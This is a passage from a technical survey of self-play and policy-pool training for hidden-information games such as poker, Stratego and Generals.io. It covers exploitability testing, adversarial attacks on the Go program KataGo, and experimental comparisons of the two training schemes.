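Liu and colleagues' NeuPL uses a single network for the whole pool, which saves memory and avoids relearning, but updating one policy can damage the others. *Simplex Neural Population Learning* (2022) points out that an ordinary PSRO response suits only the mixture it trained against. If a player later learns that an opponent uses a different mixture of the same policies, the pool may contain no good reply. A network like NeuPL's can adjust to the new mixture without another training run.

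### Running many networks at once

Graphics processors are fast because they apply the same calculation to many positions at once, and self-play with a single model takes full advantage of this. In the fighting-game tests by McDonald and colleagues, 48 games ran in parallel, so one pass through the current network could choose moves for all 96 players. When a fifth of the games use stored checkpoints, about ten opponents may each need a different network. If the program runs those networks one after another, each of those passes handles very few positions.

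In *Fast Population-Based Reinforcement Learning on a Single Machine* (2022), Flajolet, Bizon Monroc and colleagues showed how to avoid most of the extra time needed to train a pool when the networks are small and have the same structure. Their program stacks the weights of all the networks and updates them in one combined calculation. With more than 15 networks, this was at least four times as fast as updating them one at a time on all but one of the processors they tested, and about a hundred times as fast in the best case. However, all the networks have to fit in the processor's memory together, and a large network may use the processor's full capacity alone.

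### Playing a mixture with one network

A PSRO player follows a single policy through each game, so each move takes one network evaluation. Computing the mixture's move probabilities at a particular position, for example to search from there, requires running all 20 policies and weighting each by how likely it was to make the player's earlier moves.

Distillation replaces the mixture with one network:

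1. Draw a policy for each player from the mixture and play a full game.
2. Record each information state and the action taken there.
3. Repeat many times, and train a new network to predict the actions.

Playing whole games supplies the information states in the right proportions, as in NFSP's second memory. In the worked example, 100,000 games would give 2 million moves, a fifth of the training budget. McAleer and colleagues used a memory of that size to distil each round's changing policy into an average, then took 10,000 gradient steps on a small network.

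*Learning to Play against Any Mixture of Opponents* (2020) addresses a related problem by combining one stored response per opponent policy into a response to a mixture of those policies. The combined model grows with the number of opponents, but a distilled network the size of a single response performed as well, with slightly higher variance.

The distilled network adds its own errors, and an opponent can steer play towards the positions where they occur. Suppose the network's probabilities differ from the mixture's by one percentage point at every decision, and a player makes ten decisions per game. The network then departs from the mixture in up to 10 per cent of games. Each departure can turn a win into a loss, a difference of two points, so the network could lose up to 0.2 points per game, which is more than the worst-case error from the payoff table. Reweighting the mixture later requires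 the original policies and another round of distillation.

### The hidden costs of a single model

The single model appears to take the fewest steps in the table because the table includes only one successful run. The model needs the right regularisation schedule, and testing each schedule takes a full run. Testing ten would take 100 million steps, more than five times as many as the best-response pool takes.

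The tuning needed depends on the game. Sokota and colleagues found the schedule critical in Stratego, whereas Straka and colleagues got similar results in Generals.io from three schedules. They suspect that the range over which the learning rate falls matters more than the shape of the curve, but they ran each schedule once. Pools need tuning too. The PSRO survey lists settings, such as the minimum share for each policy and the weight on diversity, that often take repeated runs to adjust for each game.

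Single models also need a lot of data. Straka and colleagues trained for seven days on four graphics processors. Each training iteration used 262,144 game turns per processor and took 9 to 20 seconds, which implies roughly 30 to 70 billion turns in total. Extra rewards for intermediate goals sped up early training, giving a lead of 150 Elo points after one day and 90 after two, but someone has to design them for each game.

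Some runs fail or cycle. In one set of five runs that differed only in random seed, two made little progress for the first 16 and 20 hours, respectively, of a 24-hour test, and one of them finished below every run of the slower standard method. If one run in three fails, a trainer needs 1.5 runs on average to get a good one, or 15 million steps in the worked budget. Repeating a failed response in a best-response pool takes only 500,000 steps, if the trainer notices the failure before building further rounds on it.

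### What fast simulators change

Running the game itself on a graphics processor makes environment steps much faster. In *BluffJAX*, Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo (2026) report about 20 million steps per second on one graphics processor for the slowest of their ten hidden-information games. With 1,000 or more games running in parallel, their library is at least ten times as fast as libraries that run on ordinary processors. Straka and colleagues' simulator reaches 42.8 million turns per second, compared with 8,800 for its predecessor on a 64-thread machine. Sokota and colleagues aimed for about 10 million board updates per second in Stratego. The table shows how long simulation alone would take for 18 million steps, the total for the best-response pool.

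| Simulator | Steps per second | Time for 18 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Generals.io, older version | 8,800 | 34 minutes |
| FootsiesGym, one process | 19,000 | 16 minutes |
| FootsiesGym, four processes | 52,500 | 6 minutes |
| BluffJAX, slowest game | 20 million | 1 second |
| Generals.io, new version | 42.8 million | 0.4 seconds |

The two GPU speeds come from tests with random moves. Choosing moves with a network and learning from them takes most of the time in training. The Generals.io simulator would need about a tenth of a second for the 262,144 turns of one iteration, even at the speed it reaches with 256 parallel games, half as many as in training.

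An iteration with 512 gradient steps took about 20 seconds and one with 128 took about 9, so each gradient step took about 0.03 seconds. The rest of the iteration, mainly choosing moves, took about 5 seconds. Training on only a quarter of the moves, chosen as in Ataraxos, therefore roughly halved the time per iteration. After 24 hours, runs that trained on only some of the moves were 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of runs that trained on all of them.

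By these figures, a turn in an evaluation game takes between a quarter and three fifths as much compute as a turn in training, because it needs no gradient steps. Counting steps therefore overstates the compute needed for a payoff table when networks are large. With small networks and a fast simulator, the table's 8 million steps take little time, so evaluation is not a strong reason to avoid a best-response pool.

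The case for the single model is stronger when networks are large. On the older Generals.io simulator, simulating 30 to 70 billion turns would alone have taken between six weeks and three months. The new simulator removes that obstacle, and the single model can use every turn to train one network. A best-response pool still needs gradient steps to train a new response in every round.

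## Testing how close a trained policy is to equilibrium

Researchers usually measure how close a policy is to equilibrium by its exploitability, the average gain of a best-responding opponent. Scores against training opponents don't measure this, because a learner that cycles through strategies without converging still beats its latest opponent. In games of moderate size, researchers can compute exploitability exactly. In larger games, they train an opponent to exploit the policy, which gives a lower bound on exploitability. Matches against other policies require the least computation but are the weakest test.

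### Computing a best response exactly

Against a fixed policy, an adversary's best response takes one pass backwards through the game:

1. For every history, work out the probability that the deal and the fixed policy lead there, leaving out the adversary's own choices.
2. Start at the adversary's last decisions. At each information state, average each action's payoff over the histories in that state, weighted by those probabilities, and pick the best action.
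3. Use the resulting values to do the same one decision earlier, and continue back to the start.

Suppose player one in Kuhn poker chooses every action with probability one half, and the adversary is player two. When the adversary holds the queen and faces a bet, player one is equally likely to hold the king or the jack, because uniform play bets both equally often. Calling earns 0 on average and folding loses 1, so the adversary calls. A program that chose the adversary's action separately for each history would overstate exploitability, because it would call against the jack and fold to the king, earning 0.5 on average, which requires seeing the hidden card.

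| Adversary's card | Best action after a bet | Best action after a check | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | Call, earns 2 | Bet, earns 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Queen | Call, earns 0 | Bet, earns 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Jack | Fold, loses 1 | Bet, loses 0.5 | −0.75 |

Over the three cards, the adversary earns 5/12 of a coin per hand. The same calculation for an adversary in player one's seat gives 1/2, so the exploitability of uniform play is half of 11/12, or 0.458. Reddi and colleagues report the same figure, along with 2.374 for uniform play in Leduc poker. Both numbers can be used to check new software. A program that outputs 0.917 and 4.75 instead is reporting NashConv, which is twice the exploitability.

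### Exact tests with millions of information states

Leduc poker has fewer than 10,000 game states, so a program can go through them one at a time. Abrupt dark hex on the 3-by-3 board has 29 billion. The exp-a-spiel package, which Rudolph and colleagues released with their benchmark, handles such games with the sequence form, which turns a policy into a list with one number for every action at every information state. Each number is the probability that the player's own choices lead to that state and then to that action. If x and y are the two players' lists, player one's average payoff is xᵀAy, where the matrix A combines the payoffs with the probabilities of chance events such as the deal. The sequence form is roughly a thousand times more compact than the full game tree.

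The package then takes three steps:

1. Convert both policies into their lists. For a neural network, this means computing its action probabilities at every information state, up to 27 million of them.
2. Multiply A by y. The result gives the payoff that each of player one's action sequences collects against player two's policy. Do the same for player two.
3. Go backwards through each player's information states, picking the best action at each, and add the two best-response payoffs. Halving the sum gives exploitability.

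The second step takes most of the time. The package generates the entries of A as it needs them, because A is too large to store. On a 3-by-3 board each player has nine possible first moves, so the package divides the work into 81 openings and shares them among processor threads.

On a 24-core server with 256 gigabytes of memory, exp-a-spiel computed a best response in 27 seconds for each version of phantom tic-tac-toe and 47 seconds for each version of dark hex. OpenSpiel's general-purpose routine ran out of memory on all four games. On a version of Liar's Dice where each player has two four-sided dice, exp-a-spiel took 0.45 seconds and OpenSpiel took 527 seconds.

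A policy that searches before it moves is much harder to test this way, even in these games. Running a one-second search at each of 27 million information states would take about ten months on one machine. Games like Stratego and no-limit hold'em have far too many states for any exact test of this kind.

### Training an opponent to attack the policy

In large games, researchers replace the exact best response with an approximate one:

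1. Freeze the policy.
2. For each seat, train an attacker against it with reinforcement learning.
3. Play new games between the frozen policy and each attacker, with the attacker's learning switched off.
4. Combine the two seats' results in the exploitability formula.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, credit Finbarr Timbers and colleagues with developing the approach under the name approximate best response.

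The result is only a lower bound on exploitability, because the best response does at least as well as any attacker. In the Kuhn poker example, suppose the attacker in player two's seat learns the best response except for betting the jack after a check. It then earns 1/3 of a coin per hand instead of 5/12, which lowers the estimated exploitability of uniform play to 0.417. The attacker's results would not reveal the missed bluff.

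A clearly negative estimate means the search failed, and the tester should train the attackers again. Attackers that copied the policy's own play would have gains that add up to zero across the two seats, so an estimate clearly below zero means the trained attackers did worse than copies would have done.

The tester must also freeze the whole player, including any search or filtering of moves, not just the network. If the player is a mixture over a pool, it has to draw a policy secretly before each game. Suppose the pool for weighted rock-paper-scissors holds the three pure moves, and the player mixes them in the equilibrium proportions. This mixture can't be exploited, but a tester who trained a separate attacker against each member would win 1 against rock, 1 against paper and 2 against scissors, a weighted average of 1.25. In a longer game, the attacker also needs to remember earlier moves,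 since these reveal which member of the pool it is facing.

### The attacker's budget and seeds

Holeček and Lisý use a protocol that suits games too large for exact computation. For each frozen policy, they train ten PPO attackers per seat for 3,000 gradient steps each, varying only the random seed. They play 100,000 games with each attacker, take the best result in each seat and add the two. Their comparison covers five methods, two games, ten training runs and three checkpoints per run, so it requires 6,000 attackers. They warn that the numbers are comparable only between policies attacked with the same budget, and not with exact NashConv.

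A longer attack can exploit an agent that withstood a shorter one. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*, Ding, Su and colleagues (2022) trained agents on two-player video games and attacked each one for 10,000 matches from three random starts. They then ran a 50,000-match attack on the agents that had looked safe. These agents were still hard to exploit in four of five video games, but the longer attack succeeded in Double Dunk, a basketball game.

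They also tested the attacker by training it against a known equilibrium policy in two small random games. A perfect attacker would have earned 0.29 in the first game and 0.13 in the second, but theirs earned 0.26 and 0.04. A tester can run a similar check in any game by training the attacker against a policy with an obvious weakness, such as an early checkpoint, and seeing whether the attacker finds the weakness.

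Taking the best of several seeds introduces a small error in the other direction. If ten attackers are equally good, the luckiest looks better than it is. In a game with payoffs of +1 and −1, its measured gain exceeds its true gain by about 0.05 when each attacker plays 1,000 evaluation games, but by only about 0.005 when each plays 100,000. With few games, the measured gain, which is meant as a lower bound on exploitability, can exceed the true exploitability. Picking the best attacker on one set of games and measuring its gain on another avoids this error.

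A report of an approximate test should therefore include:

- whether the number is exploitability or NashConv
- the attacker's learning algorithm, starting weights and number of training steps
- the attackers' learning curves, since a curve that is still rising means that the bound is loose
- the number of attacker seeds for each seat, and how the tester chose among them
- the spread across separate training runs of the tested method, which is different from the spread across attackers

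### Matches and ratings

Matches against other policies need no new training, and most papers on large games report them. They measure strength against particular opponents. Suppose five policies for weighted rock-paper-scissors play a round-robin tournament:

| Policy | Rock, paper, scissors | Average payoff in the tournament | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0, 1, 0 | 0.225 | 1 |
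| Equilibrium | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | −0.035 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −0.075 | 0.3 |
| A | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | −0.115 | 0.4 |

The policy that always plays paper wins the tournament because A, B and C all play rock more often than scissors. It beats each of them and breaks even with the equilibrium policy, but an opponent who always plays scissors beats it in every game. The equilibrium policy comes second because it breaks even with everyone.

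An Elo rating reduces these results to one number per policy, so it has the same problem. It also depends on which other policies are in the pool. Adding ten copies of A to the tournament would raise the average of always playing paper from 0.225 to 0.35 without changing any policy.

Experiments show the same difference between the two kinds of test. On a 13-card version of Goofspiel, Holeček and Lisý's best method had an approximate NashConv of 0.17, compared with 0.36 to 0.73 for methods that didn't learn a model of the game. Only the gap to the nearest rival is within the spread between training runs. Head-to-head win rates showed no difference between the methods. In a boxing game, Ding and colleagues found that simple self-play sometimes produced an agent that hid in a corner. They note that hiding can work against an average opponent, who may never find the agent, but an attacker that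 learned to reach the corner beat it heavily.

Testing against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that exploit those opponents' quirks, which is why *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses exact best responses. Rudolph and colleagues add that researchers have no agreed set of opponents, so readers can't compare head-to-head results across papers. Matches are still useful for catching gross errors and for measuring strength against programs that a tester can't attack freely.

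### The attacks on Go programs

KataGo, an open-source Go program trained by self-play, is far stronger than any human player. Wang and colleagues trained attackers that beat it in more than 97 per cent of games, even when it searched enough to be superhuman. Training the attackers took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The attackers lose to amateurs, who in turn lose to KataGo, so the results are circular.

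The attacker's network started from random weights and learned only from its own moves in games against a frozen KataGo. The attacker's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A new network loses almost every game to a superhuman program and learns little, so Wang and colleagues began with older KataGo checkpoints that searched little, and moved to a harder version each time the attacker won often enough.

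The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, which worked mainly when KataGo played without search. Training this attacker took only 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. After Wang and colleagues blocked the trick, a second attacker learned to make KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The second attacker won 72 per cent of games even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

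The attackers found positions that KataGo misjudged. They were not exploiting predictable choices, as they would in poker, because Go has no hidden information and perfect play needs no randomness. An agent for a hidden-information game can both misjudge positions and play too predictably. The attacks show that strong match results can hide weaknesses, but they don't measure how exploitable self-play agents are in poker or Stratego.

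Later defences made the attacks harder but did not stop them. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, the first of which was KataGo's own. KataGo's developer had begun starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions based on the ring attack. The new networks defended well against the original attacker. But after further training, a ring attacker beat the December 2023 network in 65 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and in 27 per cent at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same work. Another attacker won 91 per cent of games at 512 positions per move with an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason.

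The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The final version usually beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, but it lost 42 per cent of games to the ninth attacker, even when it searched 65,536 positions per move. A separately trained attacker, using less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation, won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096, so the defence helped when KataGo searched more.

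The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small local patches, with a transformer. The transformer version lost 78 per cent of its games to a ring attacker.

Defending against a known attack was easy in these experiments, so a policy's results against old attackers are weak evidence of how exploitable it is. Testers need to train new attackers after every change to the policy. Even a new attacker can fail against an exploitable policy. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly, but the ninth attacker also beat the defenders from those rounds, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck.

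### Signs of failure during training

Training attackers for every checkpoint is expensive, so cheaper signals have to show when something has gone wrong between full tests.

One test is to play the learner against its old checkpoints. Falling scores can mean that it has forgotten old strategies, but they can also mean that it is improving. In weighted rock-paper-scissors, a policy that always plays paper earns 1 per game against an old checkpoint that always plays rock, while the equilibrium policy earns 0. A learner that moves from always playing paper to the equilibrium therefore scores worse against rock, even though it becomes less exploitable. An average score below break-even is a clear warning, because an equilibrium policy never loses on average when it plays both seats equally often.

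A win matrix shows more. The trainer plays every checkpoint against every earlier one and arranges the results in a table. If later checkpoints beat all earlier ones, the policy is getting stronger, at least against its own past. If the results repeat in diagonal bands, training is cycling. The table below shows this for weighted rock-paper-scissors training that starts from rock and responds only to the latest opponent. Policy 1 is paper, the best response to that starting rock:

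| New policy | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Against 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (scissors) | win | | | | |
| 3 (rock) | loss | win | | | |
| 4 (paper) | tie | loss | win | | |
| 5 (scissors) | win | tie | loss | win | |
| 6 (rock) | loss | win | tie | loss | win |

If policies saved during training are cycling, a matrix of their results against each other can show each one beating the policy one step earlier, losing to the one two steps earlier and tying with the one three steps earlier. A matrix of near-ties is harder to interpret, because the policies may have converged, or they may be circling the equilibrium too closely for a few hundred games per pairing to show it.

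Entropy measures how random the policy is. In weighted rock-paper-scissors it is 1.10 for uniform play, 1.04 at equilibrium and 0 for a single move. If it collapses early, the policy has usually stopped mixing and become predictable. Rudolph and colleagues got the best average results in their games with entropy bonus coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2. Popular reinforcement learning libraries set the default between 0 and 0.01, so keeping the default may cause the collapse. Low entropy is harmless where the best action is clear, as in walking towards a target or in 3-by-3 dark hex, so the trainer should measure it separately at decisions where the policy ought to mix.

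If new responses in a best-response pool gain nothing, the mixture may be close to equilibrium or the learner may be weak. Researchers can distinguish these cases by training an attacker outside the pool with a larger training budget or a different algorithm. Ding and colleagues trained such attackers against the final PSRO mixtures, and in Boxing the attackers won by about 85 points per game.

The trainer can attack the newest policy and the average policy with the same training budget. A large gap between the two results is normal for fictitious play, double oracle and CFR, whose guarantees don't cover the newest policy. In regularised self-play, where the newest policy is supposed to converge, a large gap means the policy is still cycling.

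| Sign | Likely problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Results against old checkpoints fall below break-even | Forgetting | Play more games against the pool and keep older checkpoints in it, or strengthen the pull towards a slowly moving reference policy |
| The win matrix has diagonal bands | Cycling | Use smaller updates and a stronger penalty, or train against a mixture of past policies |
| Entropy collapses where the policy should mix | Too little regularisation | Raise the entropy bonus or shrink it more slowly |
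| New pool members gain nothing, but an outside attacker does | Weak best responses | Train responses for longer and from several starting points, and add the attacker to the pool |
| The average policy is far less exploitable than the newest | The newest policy is still circling | Use the average, distilled into one network if necessary, or shrink the learning rate and penalty together for longer |
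| One attacker seed does much better than the others | The attack budget is too small | Train more attackers for longer before trusting the estimate |

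## How the two schemes compare in experiments

A clean test of the two schemes would give both the same learning algorithm, network, number of simulated steps and tuning effort, and change only the opponents. It would repeat each run with many random seeds and measure exploitability, either exactly or by using well-trained attackers to estimate it. No experiment described here does all this. Some compare complete algorithms that differ in much more than their opponents, and others change only the opponents but measure wins against a few programs instead of exploitability.

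### Pool algorithms and tuned policy gradients

The largest comparison is the benchmark of 7,000 training runs by Rudolph and colleagues, who tested seven algorithms:

- PPO, magnetic mirror descent and phasic policy gradient (a relative of PPO that trains the policy and the critic in separate phases), which all train one current model
- R-NaD, which also trains one current model but changes the reward
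- NFSP and PSRO, which train against past policies
- ESCHER, a neural version of CFR

Four of the five games were the ordinary and abrupt versions of phantom tic-tac-toe and 3-by-3 dark hex. The fifth was Liar's Dice, in which each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice. Players take turns making higher and higher claims about how many of the four dice show a given face, until one challenges the last claim. This version has 15.7 million information states.

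The runs came in two stages:

1. For each algorithm and game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, for 10 million steps per run. This took 5,250 runs.
2. They took the five settings with the lowest average exploitability and ran each again with ten new seeds. This took another 1,750 runs.

The new seeds prevent a setting that did well by chance in the first stage from looking better than it is. The benchmark used more than 345,000 hours of processor time, or about 49 hours per run.

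The three ordinary policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability, at roughly the same level. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but were usually worse. PSRO did poorly in most games, and ESCHER was far behind in all of them. Matches between the selected policies gave a similar ranking. The results don't show a clean split between single models and pools, because R-NaD is a single-model method and also usually did worse than the policy-gradient methods.

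In ordinary dark hex, several PSRO settings found an equilibrium with some seeds but not others. Because the first player can always win that game with a deterministic policy, exploitability depends only on the first player's policy, and a pool needs just one good policy. PSRO did badly in both versions of phantom tic-tac-toe and in abrupt dark hex.

Part of the gap may come from the learning algorithms and network setup rather than the opponents. The NFSP and PSRO programs used deep Q-learning and trained a separate network for each seat. The policy-gradient programs used one network for both seats, so every game trained it on both. The benchmark did not include PSRO with PPO as its learner, or PPO against a pool of its own checkpoints.

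Tuning may also have favoured the policy gradients. The 50 settings varied randomly around default values, most of which came from the software each implementation was based on. But Rudolph and colleagues took the policy gradients' default entropy bonus from the original work on magnetic mirror descent, which had already used phantom tic-tac-toe and abrupt dark hex as test games. They had predicted that the other algorithms would lose, and they published all the tuning results so readers could check whether the search was fair.

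The paper also lists other limits. Four of the games are much alike. The paper tests only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, although there are dozens of published variants, especially of PSRO. The search for settings may have missed good ones far from the defaults. Preliminary tests also suggested that every algorithm would keep improving after 10 million steps, so longer training could change the ranking.

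The short budget was probably hardest on the algorithms that learn from past policies. Fictitious play is slow in these games even without neural networks. Rudolph and colleagues also ran exact solvers, which update every information state, for 512 iterations, with these exploitabilities:

| Game | Fictitious play | CFR | Discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark hex | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
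| Abrupt dark hex | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.001 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0004 |

Magnetic mirror descent reached an exploitability of about 0.20 in abrupt dark hex after 10 million steps, as estimated by trained attackers, whose estimates are lower bounds. So 512 rounds of exact best responses did about as well as one neural network in a single modest run. A neural method that trained 512 separate responses in the same 10 million steps would have fewer than 20,000 steps for each. This suggests that some of NFSP's weakness in the benchmark comes from fictitious play itself rather than from how well its networks learned.

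### Adding checkpoints to the same learner

The fighting-game experiments by McDonald and colleagues come closer to changing only the opponents. They trained four methods for 25 million steps each, with five random seeds:

- PPO with a fixed entropy bonus
- PPO with an entropy bonus that shrinks to zero
- EMAgnet, which pulls the policy towards a moving average of its own weights
- PPO with a prioritised pool of 16 checkpoints, which supplied a fifth of the opponents

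The pool method used all the same settings as PPO with the shrinking bonus, including the network, the learning rate and the bonus, so any difference between their results comes from the pool or from chance.

McDonald and colleagues then played every seed of each method against every seed of the others, for 2,400 games per pairing. The pool method won on average against all three single-model methods. They also trained three PPO attackers against each final policy, or 15 per method. The pool policies did significantly better against these attackers than the EMAgnet policies, but neither the pool nor the EMAgnet policies differed significantly from those of either version of PPO.

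EMAgnet also beat both versions of PPO in matches and came second of the four. But attackers earned the most against it, so it was probably the easiest to exploit, which McDonald and colleagues' match results alone would not have shown.

The pool and PPO may differ in exploitability even though the measured difference was not significant, because five training runs per method are enough to detect only large differences. Each attacker's final score came from about 140 games, so its win rate is typically off by about four percentage points.

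The attackers may also have missed an important weakness. The game's strongest move requires a player to hold the attack button for 15 steps and then release it while pressing forward or back. A player who acts at random does this about once in 100,000 tries. None of the four methods learned to use the move consistently, though PPO with the fixed bonus used it briefly before dropping it. The attackers used the same learning algorithm and settings as that version of PPO, so they probably had the same trouble learning the move. McDonald and colleagues tuned all the methods by a few rounds of trial and error and make no definite claim about which is best.

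A plausible explanation is that training against a pool prepares a policy for strategies that other training runs also tend to find, which helps in matches between those runs. An attacker can search for strategies that no run has found, and training against 16 checkpoints from one learner does little to prepare a policy for those.

The experiments in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* suggest the opposite. In Big 2, four players compete to be the first to get rid of all their cards. Each method trained for 320,000 games on a laptop and then played 1,000 games against three copies of each of three simple programs. A player as strong as its opponents would win 25 per cent of its games. The table shows win rates for PPO and for a method that learns the value of each action from final scores.

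| Learner | Training opponents | Against random play | Against a greedy program | Against the strongest program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Current model | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO | Old checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| PPO | Strongest program only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Action values | Current model | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Action values | Old checkpoints | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
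| Action values | Strongest program only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

Training against the current model beat training against checkpoints in all six comparisons. It even beat training against the strongest program alone when that program was the test opponent. But its lead over checkpoint training is small. For PPO tested against the strongest program, the lead is 2.9 percentage points, with a typical error of about 2.2 points from playing 1,000 games per policy. Two of the leads for the action-value learner, 5.1 and 6.1 points, are too large to be explained by chance in the test games. They could still come from variation between training runs, since each setting had only one random seed.

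The two schemes may also differ in how many moves the model learns from. When the current model plays itself in Big 2, it holds all four seats and learns from every move. In training against the fixed program, the learner held one seat. If it also held one seat in the checkpoint runs, it had about a quarter as many moves to learn from in total, since the experiment held the number of games constant.

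Big 2 is also a poor test of equilibrium play. With four players, an equilibrium policy doesn't guarantee any particular payoff, because the other three can change their play in ways that hurt a player who follows it. The test opponents were fixed programs, so the results don't measure exploitability or forgetting. In AlphaStar's tests, the main benefit of a pool was less forgetting.

### A pool as the last of several additions

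Generals.io is a strategy game in which two players spread armies across a grid and try to capture the enemy's general. Each player sees only their own cells and the cells next to them, plus a scoreboard with the total land and army of each side. Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, describe an agent that they built up in four stages:

1. The network learned to predict the moves in 16,320 games involving strong human players.
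2. It improved by playing earlier versions of itself, using PPO.
3. They added reward shaping, which gives a player small rewards for gaining land, army or castles relative to the opponent.
4. They added a pool of the three most recent versions as opponents.

The pool's members always played their most likely move. Straka and Schmid found that learners facing opponents who sampled their moves from their probabilities focused on punishing the resulting blunders and did not learn sounder play. A learner replaced the oldest member of the pool when it won 45 per cent of its games against the pool. The threshold is below half because the learner still sampled its moves, and it won about 55 per cent when both sides played their most likely moves.

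Each version then played 2,000 games against every other. The table shows how often the version in each row won.

| Version | Against imitation only | Against self-play | Against reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 68.8% | | |
| With reward shaping | 73.6% | 71.9% | |
| With shaping and pool | 73.6% | 78.4% | 70.2% |

The pool looks nearly as valuable as reward shaping in direct matches. Each version played the one before it, and the version that added shaping won 71.9 per cent of the time, while the version that added the pool won 70.2 per cent. But the pool brought no gain against the agent that imitated human players, which lost exactly as often to the last two versions. The gain appeared only against other agents trained by self-play, as may also have happened in the fighting game.

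Straka and Schmid added the stages in sequence and report no version trained for the same extra time without a pool, so some of the 70.2 per cent may come from longer training. The pool was also small, and a short window of recent policies may lengthen a cycle rather than end it.

Looking back on the project in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, Straka (2026) gives more weight to reward shaping than to the pool. Without shaping, self-play always settled on one very aggressive style, and the agent ranked around 100th on the public ladder. With shaping and the pool, it reached the top 25, and Straka thinks most of this climb was "likely reward shaping alone". The ladder results can't separate the two effects because both changes were introduced there together, but the equal scores against the imitation agent are consistent with Straka's view.

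Straka's account also describes the pool somewhat differently, as starting with three agents trained under different shaping rewards, each with its own style, and adding a new version after it won 60 per cent of its games. Such a pool is more varied than three successive snapshots of one learner, so its results may not carry over to an ordinary checkpoint pool.

### Dropping the pool and changing everything else

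A year later the same project dropped the pool and produced a much stronger agent. Straka and colleagues deployed it on the public ladder for two months, where it finished first in all ten weekly rankings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It won 22 of 23 games against the 2025 agent and lost the other because of a connection failure.

The two strongest human players on the ladder also lost to the program, by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. Both knew they were playing a program. The first had a fair chance to find a repeatable weakness over 256 games, though this is a much weaker test than training an attacker. Straka and colleagues didn't measure exploitability.

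These results show that a single model can reach superhuman play in a large game with hidden information. They don't show that removing the pool helped, because almost everything else changed as well:

| | 2025 agent | 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training opponents | Three earlier versions | The current model |
| Starting point | Imitation of human games | Random weights |
| Rewards | Winning, plus land, army and castles | Winning only |
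| Network | Convolutional, with only its output layers trained in self-play | Transformer, trained throughout |
| Training time | 36 hours on one graphics processor | Seven days on four |
| Simulator speed | About 3,500 turns per second | About 43 million turns per second |

Straka says that the new simulator is about 10,000 times as fast as the old one, based on about 50 million steps per second against a reported 3,500. In the paper's own benchmark, the new simulator was 78 times as fast when both ran on a 64-thread machine. On a graphics processor, it was about 4,900 times as fast as the old one at its best on the 64-thread machine. So the better code and the move to a graphics processor contributed roughly equally.

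The new agent also trained on far more moves than the 2025 agent. Straka gives 142.56 million samples for the 2025 agent and 260 billion timesteps for the new one. The batch sizes in the paper imply about 82 billion moves for a run of 39,000 iterations, so the 260 billion may count something else, perhaps several runs. Even at 82 billion, the new agent learned from more than 500 times as many moves.

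Straka argues that the earlier additions made up for a shortage of games. An agent with little experience needs human examples to start winning, extra rewards to learn which moves mattered, and a pool of varied opponents to avoid fixating on one style. With billions of games, it no longer needs them. Straka and colleagues removed all three additions at once and never tested the new agent with a pool, so this explanation remains untested for the pool.

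There is some evidence on reward shaping, but the project's reports conflict. Straka writes that shaped agents learned more slowly at first and later got worse. The paper's experiment, with four seeds for each reward, instead found that shaped agents had an early lead that shrank with more training. This result fits the idea that such additions matter less as agents gain experience. It is unclear whether the same holds for a pool, because extra rewards help a learner work out which moves mattered, while a pool guards against cycling, which more data doesn't necessarily cure.

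The new agent also relied on its earlier versions, because Straka and colleagues ran it with a moving average of its weights over roughly the last thousand iterations. They suggest that the average keeps some skill against opponents the current model no longer meets, which is one purpose of a pool. In direct matches from iteration 4,000 on, the averaged network led the newest one by a mean of 65 Elo points. At iteration 39,000 the lead was 32 points.

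Straka justifies dropping the pool by citing convergence results for magnetic mirror descent, arguing that PPO's clipping serves the same purpose as that algorithm's penalty for moving away from the previous policy. Those results assume exact updates, so they offer little assurance that a network with 15 million weights will converge.

Other bots have since caught up, and the agent had already slipped to second on the ladder when Straka wrote the essay. Arnold (2026) describes entering a bot contest, hosted by Equilibre Technologies and UFAL, that used a modified version of the game. With a little over $1,000 of computing credits and little background in multi-agent learning, Arnold came third of 116 in the one-week sprint. The bot then slipped to fifth of 157 as others improved. The creator of the winning bot also had the top-ranked bot on the public ladder. The account shows how cheaply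 one person can now build a strong agent for this game. It doesn't show which of the two schemes is better, because the contest ranked whole systems that differed in their builders, budgets and methods.

### Games with two different roles

In all the games so far, one network can play every seat. When the two sides have different jobs, such as attacking and defending, a single-model scheme has to train two models that keep adapting to each other, and a small change in one can make the other's skills useless.

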